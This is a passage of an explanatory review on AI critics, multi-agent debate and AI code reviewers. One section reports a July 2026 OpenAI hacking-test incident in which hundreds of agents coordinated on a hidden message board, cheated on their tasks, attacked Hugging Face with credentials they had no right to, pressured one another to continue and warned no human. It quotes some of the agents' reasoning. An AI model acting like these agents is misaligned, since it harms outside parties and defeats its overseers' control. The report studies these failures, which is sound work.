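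An agent in training cannot refuse a critique, because it learns to reproduce every accepted flag. In the terms used earlier, uptake of false alarms is 100%, so the critic has to be precise. To limit false alarms, Zeng and colleagues told the expert to pass a step when in doubt and, in the customer-service tasks, kept only steps that mattered to the outcome. They also gave the expert the privileged information. Without it, the three smaller agents' success on customer service fell by an average of 7.5 points, although all three still did better than before training. The method therefore works best where somebody already knows the right answer, which is realistic for training tasks but not for new work.

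Training agents to copy a stronger model's complete attempts, without critiques, was less reliable than critique training. It did slightly better on customer service for two of the three smaller agents, but on WebShop it lowered success to between 15.0% and 19.1% because the agents kept searching for products and never bought one. They had learned to explore like the expert but not when to stop. Caddie's advice often helped larger agents with that decision.

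### Better advice or greater obedience

An adviser can raise an agent's success by being right more often or by getting the agent to follow it more often. Caddie's reward doesn't distinguish between the two. Suppose an agent would fail 100 tasks without help, and following the right advice always rescues a task. A critic that gives the right advice on 40 of them and is followed half the time rescues 20. A critic that advises more forcefully, and is right on only 25 but followed 80% of the time, also rescues 20. The second critic is riskier on tasks the agent would have solved alone, because the agent is also more likely to follow its bad advice.

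The agent's weights were frozen and it received the same instructions with Caddie as with the untrained critics, so the agent itself did not become more likely to follow a given piece of advice. But Caddie could have learned to word its advice more forcefully. For example, "Return the final answer" is harder to ignore than a suggestion to consider whether the evidence is sufficient.

Agents acted on advice from untrained critics too. In an airline task, the untrained Kimi K3 critic told the agent to change a booking immediately without asking for further confirmation. The agent obeyed and booked a $216 route when a $207 one was available. Kimi K3's own success on MuSiQue fell, which also suggests that it acted on bad advice. Some of that fall may have come from the length of the critiques, since three could take up almost a fifth of the space available for text, but Caddie's critiques took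 up space too. If agents already follow most of the advice they get, more forceful wording can't add much, so better content is the likelier explanation for Caddie's gains.

After Polezhaev and colleagues had trained Qwen3-4B directly on MuSiQue, the original Caddie critic raised its success rate with supplied passages by only 2.0 points. A new critic, trained with the improved agent, raised it by 13.9 points to 63.6%. The improved agent therefore still responded to advice. Most likely, the original critic's advice covered what the agent had already learned, while the new critic's advice addressed its remaining weaknesses.

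There is less evidence for Anthropic's tool. Anthropic notes that the benefit shrinks as the executor's ability approaches the adviser's. The quality of the advice would explain that pattern, since a stronger executor has less to learn from the adviser, but obedience alone would not. Zeng and colleagues tested their agents without an adviser, so the gains must come from what the agents learned in training.

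None of these studies reports uptake separately for good and bad advice. Polezhaev and colleagues report only that the agents followed most of Caddie's advice exactly or in part. To test whether the content or the wording of the advice matters, a third model could rewrite advice from Caddie and from an untrained critic in the same neutral tone, without changing the content, before the agent reads it. Any advantage Caddie kept would have to come from the content of its advice. A smaller advantage would mean that forceful wording explained part of the gain, which would give the developer reason to worry about what happens when Caddie is wrong.

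## Objections inside groups of AI agents

When AI agents work together as equals, any of them can object to what the others are doing, but the others don't have to answer unless a rule requires it. Developers sometimes build such groups so that the agents will catch one another's mistakes. In July 2026, such a group formed by accident at OpenAI, and hundreds of its members joined the attack on Hugging Face.

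### How a debate between models works

The usual deliberate arrangement is multi-agent debate. Choi, Zhu and Li's *Debate or Vote* (2025) describes the typical procedure:

1. Each agent answers the question alone.
2. Each agent reads the others' answers.
3. Each agent keeps or revises its own answer.
4. After a set number of rounds of reading and revising, a program usually takes a majority vote.

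The natural baseline for a debate is a plain vote, which is the same as a debate with no rounds. This baseline can be well above the accuracy of a single agent. If three agents are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, the majority is right 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4% of the time, so if their debate ends at 78%, the discussion has not improved accuracy.

Discussion matters most when the agents disagree. If each question has two possible answers, one of these three agents is correct and the other two are wrong on 18.9% of questions, while two are correct and one is wrong on 44.1%. Suppose unanimous groups never change their answer, a correct lone dissenter persuades the others in a share *a* of cases, and a wrong one does so in a share *b*. Debate is then more accurate than the vote only if 0.189*a* is greater than 0.441*b*, so a correct dissenter must succeed more than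 2.3 times as often as a wrong one. For three agents with accuracy *p*, the required ratio is *p* / (1 − *p*), the same multiplier as in Reitich's condition.

### Whether a correct minority wins

In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) used logic puzzles to find out who persuades whom. The agents have to work out from characters' statements which of them are knights, who always tell the truth, which are knaves, who always lie, and which are spies, who may do either. In one puzzle, Rachel says that she and Violet have the same role, Violet says that Rachel is telling the truth, and Olivia says that exactly one of those two is truthful. Rachel and Violet are knights, so Olivia is a knave.

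Most teams had three models, such as GPT-5 nano, Qwen Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each agent first proposed a full solution. The team then discussed the characters one at a time, and each agent could change its answer after each discussion. At the end, a majority vote settled each role, and a stronger model such as GPT-5 broke ties. The table shows how often the vote and the average agent got a whole puzzle right.

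| | 4 characters | 6 characters | 8 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote before debate | 17.3% | 6.0% | 3.3% |
| Vote after debate | 69.3% | 46.7% | 36.0% |
| Average agent before debate | 35.3% | 27.1% | 22.7% |
| Average agent after debate | 77.1% | 55.6% | 44.9% |
| One correct agent outvoted, before debate | at least 54% | at least 63% | at least 58% |
| One correct agent outvoted, after debate | at least 23% | at least 27% | at least 27% |

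The last two rows follow from the others. If two of the three agents have the whole solution right, the vote must be right too. After debate on the six-character puzzles, the agents produced about 167 correct solutions per 100 puzzles (three times 55.6). At most 140 of those can come from the 47 puzzles that the vote got right. At least 27 must therefore come from puzzles that the vote got wrong, where no more than one agent can have been right.

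Debate led many groups to accept a correct minority's answer, but in roughly a quarter or more of the puzzles, one agent still had the full solution at the end and its teammates outvoted it. Choosing one agent's answer at random after the debate would have been more accurate than the vote.

Agents that started a round in a correct majority were still right afterwards more than 97% of the time. Agents that started in a wrong majority ended up right much less often, and the rate depended on the model. It was 34.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% for GPT-5 mini, and only 3.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in one of its teams. Some of these wrong majorities were probably unanimous or faced a dissenter that was also wrong, so the rates may understate how often a correct dissenter succeeds.

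*Minority Sentinel* (2026) misreads the lowest figure, 3.6%, as evidence that agents abandon correct judgments to conform. The figure counts agents that shared the majority's wrong answer and should have changed their minds. Wu and colleagues report that agents that began in a correct minority kept their answers more readily than agents in a wrong minority gave theirs up. In these puzzles, then, a correct objection was more likely to fail because the other agents did not accept it than because the objector gave in.

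Good arguments did not guarantee success either. In the eight-character puzzles, when GPT-5 mini gave an argument that another model rated highly for soundness, its teammates ended up right 80% of the time. The figure was 93% for the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, which had different teammates. Wu and colleagues suggest that weaker models cannot tell how good an argument is. A sound objection from the best reasoner in a group may therefore fail because the other models cannot follow it.

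### Debate compared with a plain vote

In Wu and colleagues' puzzles, debate beat the initial vote by 33 to 52 percentage points, but discussion may not explain the whole gain. The tie-breaking model may have settled some roles correctly. The agents also got a second chance to reason, taking one character at a time, and none did so without reading their teammates' arguments. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, retries without a reviewer accounted for most of the apparent gain from teamwork.

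According to *Minority Sentinel*, however, *Debate or Vote* by Choi and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between debate and independent answers when the final answer was chosen in the same way.

Both results may be right. Before debate, Wu and colleagues' teams seem to have had one agent that was much better than the others, since the vote did far worse than the average agent. In a plain vote, the weaker agents can outvote the best one, but in a debate it can explain its answers. The puzzles also let weaker agents check an explanation against the characters' statements, which is harder with a question of fact. Where agents are equally good or can't check one another's claims, a vote may give most of the benefit with less computation.

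### Agreement without persuasion

An agent may join the majority without being convinced by its argument. *Silent Dissent* (2026) tested this with two-step questions, such as identifying a country and then naming its capital. The agent first answered alone. Scripted peers then unanimously gave an answer that would follow from a wrong first step, in this example the capital of another country.

The researchers examined the model's internal activity and found that agents that yielded still represented their original premise. In the example, an agent that adopted the capital its peers gave would still have represented the right country. This suggests that some agents change what they say without changing the reasoning behind it. However, a model might represent the country simply because the question describes it, so the finding doesn't prove that the agent still favours its first answer. Even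 so, a developer who counts every agent that switches as persuaded will probably overstate how much a group agrees.

### Four ways an objection can fail

Debates give every agent a turn to speak, but ordinary teams of agents may not. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025), expert annotators examined five open-source systems on 150 tasks and identified 14 kinds of failure, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). The dataset later grew to more than 1,600 annotated records from seven systems, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). The failures fall into three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not prevent them all, because a badly organised group can fail even when its members are capable.

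One of their labels, "ignored other agent's input", is too broad to explain what happened to an objection, since an agent might ignore a message because it never read it or because it read it and disagreed. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) distinguishes ignored corrections from premature consensus, in which a group settles on an answer too early. It also allows one failure to have several causes.

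For the question of whether advice works without a veto, four outcomes matter:

- *Never voiced.* An agent has a reservation but tells nobody.
- *Unread.* The agent sends its objection, but the others don't read it before they act.
- *Read and rejected.* The others consider the objection and go ahead. They may be right to.
- *Withdrawn under pressure.* The objector gives way without having received a good reason.

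A record of messages alone cannot reveal the reservations that nobody voiced. For those, researchers need the agents' reasoning as well.

### Reservations during the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and some looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave one another messages on an internal server. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board from July 8 to 13, and about 700 joined an attack.

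METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main evidence on why the agents joined. METR evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They concluded that the agents mainly hoped to learn how the test would be scored.

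There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search it. That model was one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. The cases it found show what could happen to an objection, but not how often each outcome occurred.

The agents developed their own signals for managing joint work, including HOLD, VETO and GO. Despite its name, a VETO was just a message on the board, and it worked only if the other agents chose to respect it.

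#### Reservations that agents kept to themselves

Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One noted that breaking into outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

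One exception was an agent that judged the activity malicious and stayed out, though METR does not describe it trying to dissuade the others. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risks, but kept using credentials it had no right to use.

No agent appears to have warned a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone and did not look for one. One agent that came across an exposed private key called for urgent containment, but it posted the call on the board, where only the other agents would see it.

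#### Objections that went unread or came too late

Messages on the board were also easy to miss. It received more than 63,000, not counting files, in about five days, or roughly nine a minute. One agent followed a HOLD instruction but noticed that many others were violating it, and guessed that the message queue was overwhelmed. The evidence doesn't show whether the others had read the instruction.

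Another agent announced a high-stakes plan and said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it. It waited about 40 seconds, received no reply and proceeded. Any objector would have had to find the message, think about it and answer within that time, so the silence did not show agreement.

The same convention could work when agents used it more patiently. In one team, a shared file disappeared while the agent responsible for it was not responding. A teammate hesitated to replace the file without permission, looked up how the team had handled an earlier case, and announced a countdown. When nobody objected, it uploaded its copy. The absent agent thanked the teammate when it returned.

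#### A warning that people read and rejected

The clearest rejection of a warning came from human staff, before the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27 about suspicious activity in the research environment. Staff traced the activity to an earlier run of the same hacking test, in which agents were already using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

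A week later, the agents' activity brought down the server that hosted the board. OpenAI investigated, took the server offline and resumed testing on July 7 with new protections. The next day agents built another board. A binding check would have stopped the June run, but it might not have prevented the July attack, which used a new board and a different vulnerability. Still, OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

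#### Reluctance that gave way to "GO"

Agents sometimes pressed one another to continue, but in the cases METR describes, the reluctant agent was worried about its own task, not about harm to outsiders. Some experiments could help the group but would probably make the agent that ran them fail, and agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers to run them.

One agent, KAM1196A, first agreed to such an experiment. "Coordinator assumes sacrificial," it reasoned. "We should obey collective." Later it tried to postpone the experiment for two hours. Another agent replied "STRONG_GO" and asked it to honour its commitment. That agent argued that KAM1196A had nothing to lose, because it had already seen the answer to its task by improper means and the scorer would disqualify it, whereas the results could save hundreds of others. KAM1196A noted that its gut feeling was against throwing away its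 remaining budget, but that fairness and continuity favoured going ahead, and it decided to comply. METR did not confirm that it then ran the experiment.

The message applied pressure but also gave reasons, one of which was false. The agents had inferred from a research paper that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they got their answers. METR's understanding is that OpenAI ran no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the answer it already had. KAM1196A was therefore right that it had something to lose, and it dropped its objection because of a mistake the whole group shared.

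A second agent, with a very large budget left, asked whether sacrificing itself would forfeit its chance. The others replied "GO" and "SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW", and it concluded that its prospects might already be close to zero. The agent that had first proposed a related kind of experiment was less willing, and later cancelled its own version because it judged the risk too high for the likely benefit.

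#### Objections that succeeded

In at least one case, one agent's ethical objection changed what another agent did. An agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, using an account it had reached through a compromised system. Unsure whether this was appropriate, it asked the board for "CONSENT_or_VETO". Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, meaning that it would manipulate a person to gain access. The first agent complied, writing "Clear VETO, do not email."

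The agent that received the objection had asked for one before acting, and it waited for the reply. The group also lost little by heeding the objection, since the objector suggested getting the data directly from Hugging Face instead. The objector had the same name as the agent that had found working Hugging Face credentials for the group. Its veto stopped one method of getting the data, but the objector did not challenge the attack itself.

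Practical warnings also had an effect. After one agent tried a risky procedure and never returned, others told the board not to repeat the procedure, and the agents became much more cautious about similar attempts. Unlike an objection to the goal itself, this warning had visible evidence behind it and served the goal the agents already shared.

#### Why the agents went along

Conformity is one possible explanation, but there are others. According to OpenAI, the model behind about 95% of the agents was in training while earlier agents were using a message board. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated messages from peers as instructions. Infosecurity Magazine reported that OpenAI listed "agents adopting goals from one another" as one of the four patterns behind the incident.

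The agents were also nearly all copies of one model. Agreement among seven hundred copies is much weaker evidence than agreement among seven hundred independent judges, because the copies are likely to share the same mistakes. An agent that treats the number of participants as a sign that an action is acceptable will give its own model's first judgment far too much weight.

### Designs that protect dissent

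The simplest safeguard is to have agents answer privately before they see what the others think, which puts any disagreement on record even if nobody defends it later. Kaesberg and colleagues' *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) includes a design in which every agent drafts a solution before any discussion. In Wu and colleagues' puzzles, debates that began without a clear majority ended with about 8.5 percentage points more roles correct than comparable debates that began with one. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that early disagreement is worth keeping.

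Private answers may also make agents less likely to change their minds, since most of the models Kumaran and colleagues tested switched less readily when they could see their first answer. When a dissenter is right and the majority is wrong, this makes the dissenter less likely to give in, but it also makes the majority harder to persuade.

Results also depend on how the group reaches a decision. Kaesberg and colleagues found that voting improved results by 13.2% on reasoning tasks, while consensus rules did better by 2.8% on knowledge tasks. A dissenter can keep its answer when the group votes, but some agent has to give way when the group needs consensus. The unanimity rule in Yang and colleagues' peer group went further and gave every agent a veto.

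Wu and colleagues also tested showing agents one another's confidence, letting them choose the order of discussion and adding a second round. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

A group can also include a devil's advocate, an agent whose job is to argue against the others. This guarantees an objection, but the objection alone doesn't indicate whether the group is wrong, because the agent would object to a right answer too. In the closest test so far, by Tang and Lin, constant disagreement lowered most models' accuracy. A devil's advocate can help only if its arguments are better when the group is wrong and the other agents can recognise the difference.

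A developer could also let something other than the majority judge the dissent. In Wu and colleagues' six-character puzzles, a judge that always recognised the lone correct agent would have raised the team's success rate by at least 27 percentage points. A short program could do most of this judging by checking each proposed solution against the characters' statements. The agents at OpenAI needed a way to take their doubts to someone outside the group, and the few that thought of telling a person did not look for one.

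## AI reviewers of code

AI code reviewers usually advise a person. After a programmer opens a pull request, the AI reviewer reads the diff, which lists the lines that the change adds and removes. Newer reviewers can also search the rest of the project and run the code. The reviewer posts comments next to particular lines, often with replacement code that the programmer can insert directly. The programmer can also solve the problem another way, argue, or merge the change without replying. A code reviewer normally comments on a complete proposal, unlike a critic that advises an agent mid-task, so researchers can compare the code it criticised with the code that the project finally accepted.

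### CriticGPT

OpenAI built an early critic of this kind, CriticGPT, to help contractors judge code written by ChatGPT (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). CriticGPT was a version of GPT-4. The contractors read its critiques and rated ChatGPT's answers so that OpenAI could train on the ratings.

Contractors produced training material for CriticGPT by inserting a bug into code written by ChatGPT, describing the bug, and then ranking several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew about this bug, they could tell which critiques had found it. CriticGPT learned to write critiques that would rank highly.

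In one example, a function was supposed to open only files in a folder called /safedir, and it checked that each file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would pass the check. The function would open a file in /safedir_private, for instance.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the hidden bugs than human contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The contractors wrote fewer comments, and some did not know the software libraries the code used.

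But CriticGPT also reported more trivial and nonexistent problems than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques often deleted comments and less often added their own. The edited critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer nonexistent problems, though still more than critiques by people working alone.

In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a person who read the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second raters who saw no critique lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critiques clearly influenced some ratings, but the comparison exaggerates their effect because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem. McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on the new ratings to see whether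 it would write better code.

Researchers could adjust how many passages CriticGPT criticised by giving longer critiques a bonus when choosing among several drafts. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false alarms, and in 2024 the researchers did not know which balance was best.

### Precision as a condition of being heeded

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code reviewer that OpenAI trained for everyday use as part of Codex, its coding system. The reviewer automatically checked every pull request inside the company and more than 100,000 a day outside it. Code authors made changes after 52.7% of its comments.

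The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself in the cloud. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer remains effective. However, the same model writes and reviews Codex's code, so it might overlook its own mistakes, and an overlooked mistake produces no comment that could lower either of these rates. Their test on bugs that people had already confirmed is more informative. The reviewer found a consistently smaller share of those bugs in Codex's code than in human code.

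OpenAI deliberately accepted lower recall in return for higher precision, because programmers tend to bypass a tool that wastes their time. Hospitals have met the same problem with medication alerts. Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to make the comments with the highest expected value:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that a correct comment saves 30 minutes, every comment takes 5 minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another 10. If 80% of comments are correct, the average comment saves a net 24 − 5 − 2 = 17 minutes. If only 20% are correct, the net saving is 6 − 5 − 8 = −7 minutes, so the programmer would be better off without the reviewer. The reviewer breaks even when 37.5% of its comments are correct.

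The threshold for commenting depends heavily on what is at stake. A comment about a bug that would waste ten hours is worth making even if it has only a 2.5% chance of being right, but a comment about a spelling mistake that would waste two minutes is never worth five minutes of checking. A reviewer should therefore need much less certainty to report a security flaw than a style problem. OpenAI lets each project give the reviewer its own instructions about this balance.

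Unlike the earlier arithmetic, the formula treats a false alarm as harmful even if the receiver rejects it, because a person has to spend time finding out that the comment is wrong. By contrast, when OpenAI trains models to write code, it allows an automatic checker to raise many false alarms, since no person has to read them.

But the formula also assumes that the author checks every comment, and higher recall helps only if the author reads enough of them. Suppose a strict reviewer makes 10 comments, of which 8 are right, and a thorough one makes 30, of which 12 are right. The thorough reviewer reveals four more bugs if the author reads everything. If the author reads fewer than two-thirds of the thorough reviewer's comments, chosen without knowing which are right, those comments will on average reveal fewer bugs than the strict reviewer's full set.

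Checking can also take much longer than five minutes. Trębacz (2025), in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, recalled several occasions when she thought a comment on her code was wrong and discovered only after an hour that it was right. If checking takes an hour, even a correct comment that saves 30 minutes wastes time overall. She also said that experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to evaluate the reviewer found it hard to judge comments on code they did not maintain, so estimates of its precision are uncertain.

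### Adoption in open-source projects

Open-source programmers seem much less receptive. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 GitHub projects, ending in November 2025. The projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. Of the conversations that an AI reviewer opened, 85–87% ended after the first comment.

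These adoption rates cover only comments that contained replacement code. Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion as adopted if it met four conditions:

- A later commit (a saved set of changes) in the same pull request altered the exact line where the suggestion stood.
- The new code had more in common with the suggestion than with the original.
- Nobody undid the change afterwards.
- The project merged the pull request.

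This is a strict test. If a reviewer suggests an extra line to stop a program from dividing by zero, and the author instead rejects empty lists earlier in the program, the suggestion counts as unadopted even though the author accepted the criticism and fixed the fault. A suggestion also counts as unadopted if the project abandons the whole pull request for an unrelated reason.

OpenAI counted any code change an author made to address a comment, but it does not explain how it matched changes to comments. Zhong and colleagues also have a broader, more comparable measure, which counts conversations followed by a related change of any form that survived until the merge. By that measure, 24.5% of AI reviews of human-written code led to a change without further discussion, compared with 47.6% of human reviews. So authors often act on a comment without replying to it, and a conversation that ends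 after one comment doesn't necessarily mean the comment was ignored.

Other studies have used different definitions. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) collected 54,713 comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex and counted those whose threads someone had marked as resolved. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) studied older tools that run as GitHub Actions, automatic routines that a project can install. It looked only at merged pull requests and used language models to judge whether the final code fixed at least one specific point in each comment.

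| What the researchers counted | AI reviewers | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Thread marked as resolved (Copilot, Cursor and Codex) | about 71% | not reported |
| Author changed the code (OpenAI's reviewer) | 52.7% | not reported |
| Related change followed directly and was merged (300 projects) | 24.5% | 47.6% |
| Merged code resembled the suggestion (300 projects) | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Merged code fixed a specific point (four GitHub Actions) | 0.9–19.2% | 60.0% |

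The definitions explain only part of the spread. OpenAI's figure covers one reviewer, which the company built, tuned for precision and used itself, and its programmers often had Codex make the repair. The figures for the 300 projects combine 16 AI reviewers. OpenAI also gives no rate for human comments, so readers can't tell whether 52.7% is high or low for its programmers.

The top row is the weakest evidence of repair, because a programmer can mark a thread as resolved without changing anything. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that should reject any quantity of zero or less but accepts −3. Reformatting the line makes the reviewer's comment outdated but doesn't fix the fault. The first repair rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero, the second works, and a later edit to another function brings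 the fault back. In Alenezi's artificial code histories, a rule that treated outdated comments as resolved was wrong in 72.9% of the versions where the fault remained, but the real rate on GitHub is unknown.

In Zhong and colleagues' data, AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions and people made 25,673. At the reported adoption rates, code authors adopted about 14,600 AI suggestions and 14,500 human ones. They also received about 73,400 AI suggestions that they did not adopt, compared with 11,200 from people. Whether the AI reviews were worthwhile overall depends on how long the unadopted suggestions took to check.

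### Which comments authors act on

Sun and colleagues looked for features that went with action in 2,990 AI comments that made a specific, usable point. The largest differences were these:

- *Replacement code.* Authors acted on 23.2% of comments that were more than about half code and 4.2% of comments with no code.
- *The author's experience.* Authors with at most 124 earlier commits to the project acted on 16.1% of comments. Those with more than about 1,000 acted on 3.3%.
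- *The model.* With the most popular tool, the rate was 5.5% for GPT-3.5 models and 16.4% for GPT-4 models.
- *Who asked for the review.* With the same tool, authors acted on 12.8% of comments when someone had requested the review and 6.8% when it ran automatically.

Tools that commented on particular blocks of lines also did better than tools that reviewed a whole file. Cynthia and colleagues likewise found that replacement code was the best predictor of whether a comment was resolved, and that code authors were less likely to act on long comments.

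None of this shows that adding code to a comment would make an author follow it. Small, clear faults are easier to repair in a few lines, and authors might have fixed them anyway. A programmer who requests a review probably has time to read it. The figure for requested reviews is also uncertain because it rests on 86 comments, about 11 of which led to a change. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that developers in a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar mostly preferred an AI review that was there from the start to one they had to ask for, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

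The finding on experience is the hardest to interpret. Veterans may dismiss useful comments out of habit, or they may know why the code is the way it is. In one case that Sun and colleagues describe, an AI reviewer suggested testing that a shortened data series kept exactly the same first and last timestamps as the original. A senior developer replied that shortening a series naturally drops points. The reviewer replied that the overall time range should still stay the same. The developer agreed but pointed out that rounding would make an exact comparison fail. The reviewer then proposed allowing a difference of 0.02 seconds, and the developer added that test. The project would have gained a test that failed on correct code if the first suggestion had been binding, and no test if the developer had ignored the reviewer after that mistake.

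### Neglect or sound rejection

An adoption rate of 16.6% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the suggestions were valid. If only about 17% were valid, code authors may have adopted every valid one and rejected every false alarm, which would be a good reason to keep the reviewer advisory. If 80% were valid, code authors didn't adopt about four in five of the valid ones, which would be a reason to give the reviewer more authority.

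The reasons that authors gave offer some help. Zhong and colleagues classified 383 unadopted AI suggestions to which somebody had replied.

| Reason | Share | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| The suggestion was wrong or would break the code | 28.7% | False alarm or bad repair |
| The author fixed the problem differently | 24.0% | The critique worked |
| The change was unnecessary or already made | 16.4% | False alarm |
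| The author claimed a fix, but no matching commit exists | 11.2% | Unclear |
| The author preferred another design or style | 10.2% | Matter of judgment |
| The author put it off | about 8.5% | Possible neglect |
| Unclear reply | 1.0% | Unclear |

About 45% of these replies rejected the suggestion as wrong or unnecessary, and in another 24% the critique led to a repair that the strict measure missed. Very few of the replies look like neglect. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern in a smaller sample, where 32 of 50 replies to comments that code authors had not acted on defended the existing code.

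However, anyone who replied to a comment had not ignored it. Cynthia and colleagues counted 15,652 unresolved comments, of which only 1,056, or 7%, had received any reply. Neglect would be concentrated in the other 93%, which an analysis of replies can't cover. Developers who didn't reply were probably also less likely to have fixed the problem another way. Zhong and colleagues used a broader measure that should have caught most such fixes, and they still found a direct change after only about a quarter of AI reviews.

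Authors can also be wrong when they reject a comment. A programmer with less patience than Trębacz would have given up on the hour-long checks and recorded a false alarm. None of these studies asked independent experts to judge a random sample of unanswered comments, which would be the most direct way to tell whether authors neglected them or had good reason to reject them.

Authors may have good reason to ignore some comments. OpenAI's formula counts the time spent and saved, regardless of whose time it is. The author spends the five minutes now, while the 30 minutes saved may be those of a colleague who would have had to trace the bug a year later. A comment can therefore benefit the project without being worth the author's time to read. Requiring authors to answer every comment would give them a little more reason to read the useful ones, but they would also have to answer the false alarms.

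The evidence that precision makes people pay attention is also indirect. The most common reason people give for not adopting a suggestion is that it is wrong, and respondents to the survey *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) complained both of too many AI comments and of authors who did not engage with them. But specific comments alone are not enough to get authors to act. Sun and colleagues compared four tools, and authors acted on only 6.5% of the comments from the tool with the smallest share of vague or empty comments (about 6%), compared with 19.2% for a tool with a 23% share. A proper test would randomly assign projects to a strict or a thorough setting of the same reviewer and compare how often authors acted on the valid comments that both settings produced.

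### Effects on later bugs

Even a high adoption rate would not show that the software improved. Trębacz and colleagues write that fewer merged pull requests at OpenAI now need a later bug fix, but they give no figures and no comparison group. The drop might have happened because programmers started to write different kinds of changes or because the coding models improved.

Such counts can mislead, as a study of AI-written code at one company shows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that developers opened a bug fix within a week of an AI-written pull request 5.3 percentage points more often than within a week of their other pull requests. They also opened a pull request for a new feature 4.8 points more often, which bugs would not explain, and the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The developers were busier, so the extra bug fixes were not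 evidence of worse code. OpenAI's fall in bug fixes would need the same check.

Zhong and colleagues measured the code itself and found that adopted AI suggestions made it slightly longer and more complex, whereas adopted human suggestions made it slightly less complex. The added complexity does not necessarily make the code worse. For example, adding a missing check for an empty value can prevent a crash, but it also adds a branch to the program, which raises its measured complexity.

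*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), a controlled experiment with 29 developers, provides the clearest evidence on serious bugs. Some developers reviewed programs unaided, and others started from a review written by ChatGPT. Those given the AI review kept 89% of its issues but found no more high-severity issues than those who worked alone. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) adds that the developers given the AI review found more minor issues and saved no time. The 89% acceptance rate is far above the open-source figures, perhaps because these developers were reviewing someone else's program and did not have to fix it.

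AI review can also create work for people other than the author. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) estimates that after projects adopted Copilot's reviewer, their maintainers reviewed about 14% more comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests.

### Reliance on a clean review

An AI reviewer can influence people even when it makes no comment. In the experiment with 29 developers, those who worked alone commented on widely varying parts of the code, while those who started from an AI review focused on the places it had mentioned. A respondent in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a study of an industrial deployment, worried that colleagues would assume the bot had already found any problem worth finding. Trębacz said in her talk that some people at OpenAI had started treating the reviewer's approval as a sign that code was safe to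 release. OpenAI tracks how many problems still get through, and she said the effect was not yet prominent.

An AI reviewer can reduce the number of bugs that get through even if it makes human reviewers less attentive. Suppose that 100 changes each contain a serious bug and that human reviewers alone would catch 70, so 30 get through. If an AI reviewer with a recall of 60% goes first and developers fix everything it finds, 40 bugs remain. The human reviewers then have to catch 10 of those, or 25%, to match the earlier result. If a clean AI review makes them so careless that they catch fewer than 10, more bugs get through than before.

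With a recall of 40%, 60 of 100 bugs remain, and people have to catch half of them to break even. Choosing precision over recall makes comments more credible, which helps code authors take them seriously, but a clean review then rules out fewer bugs, a drawback that OpenAI's formula leaves out. The remaining bugs may also be harder for people to spot.

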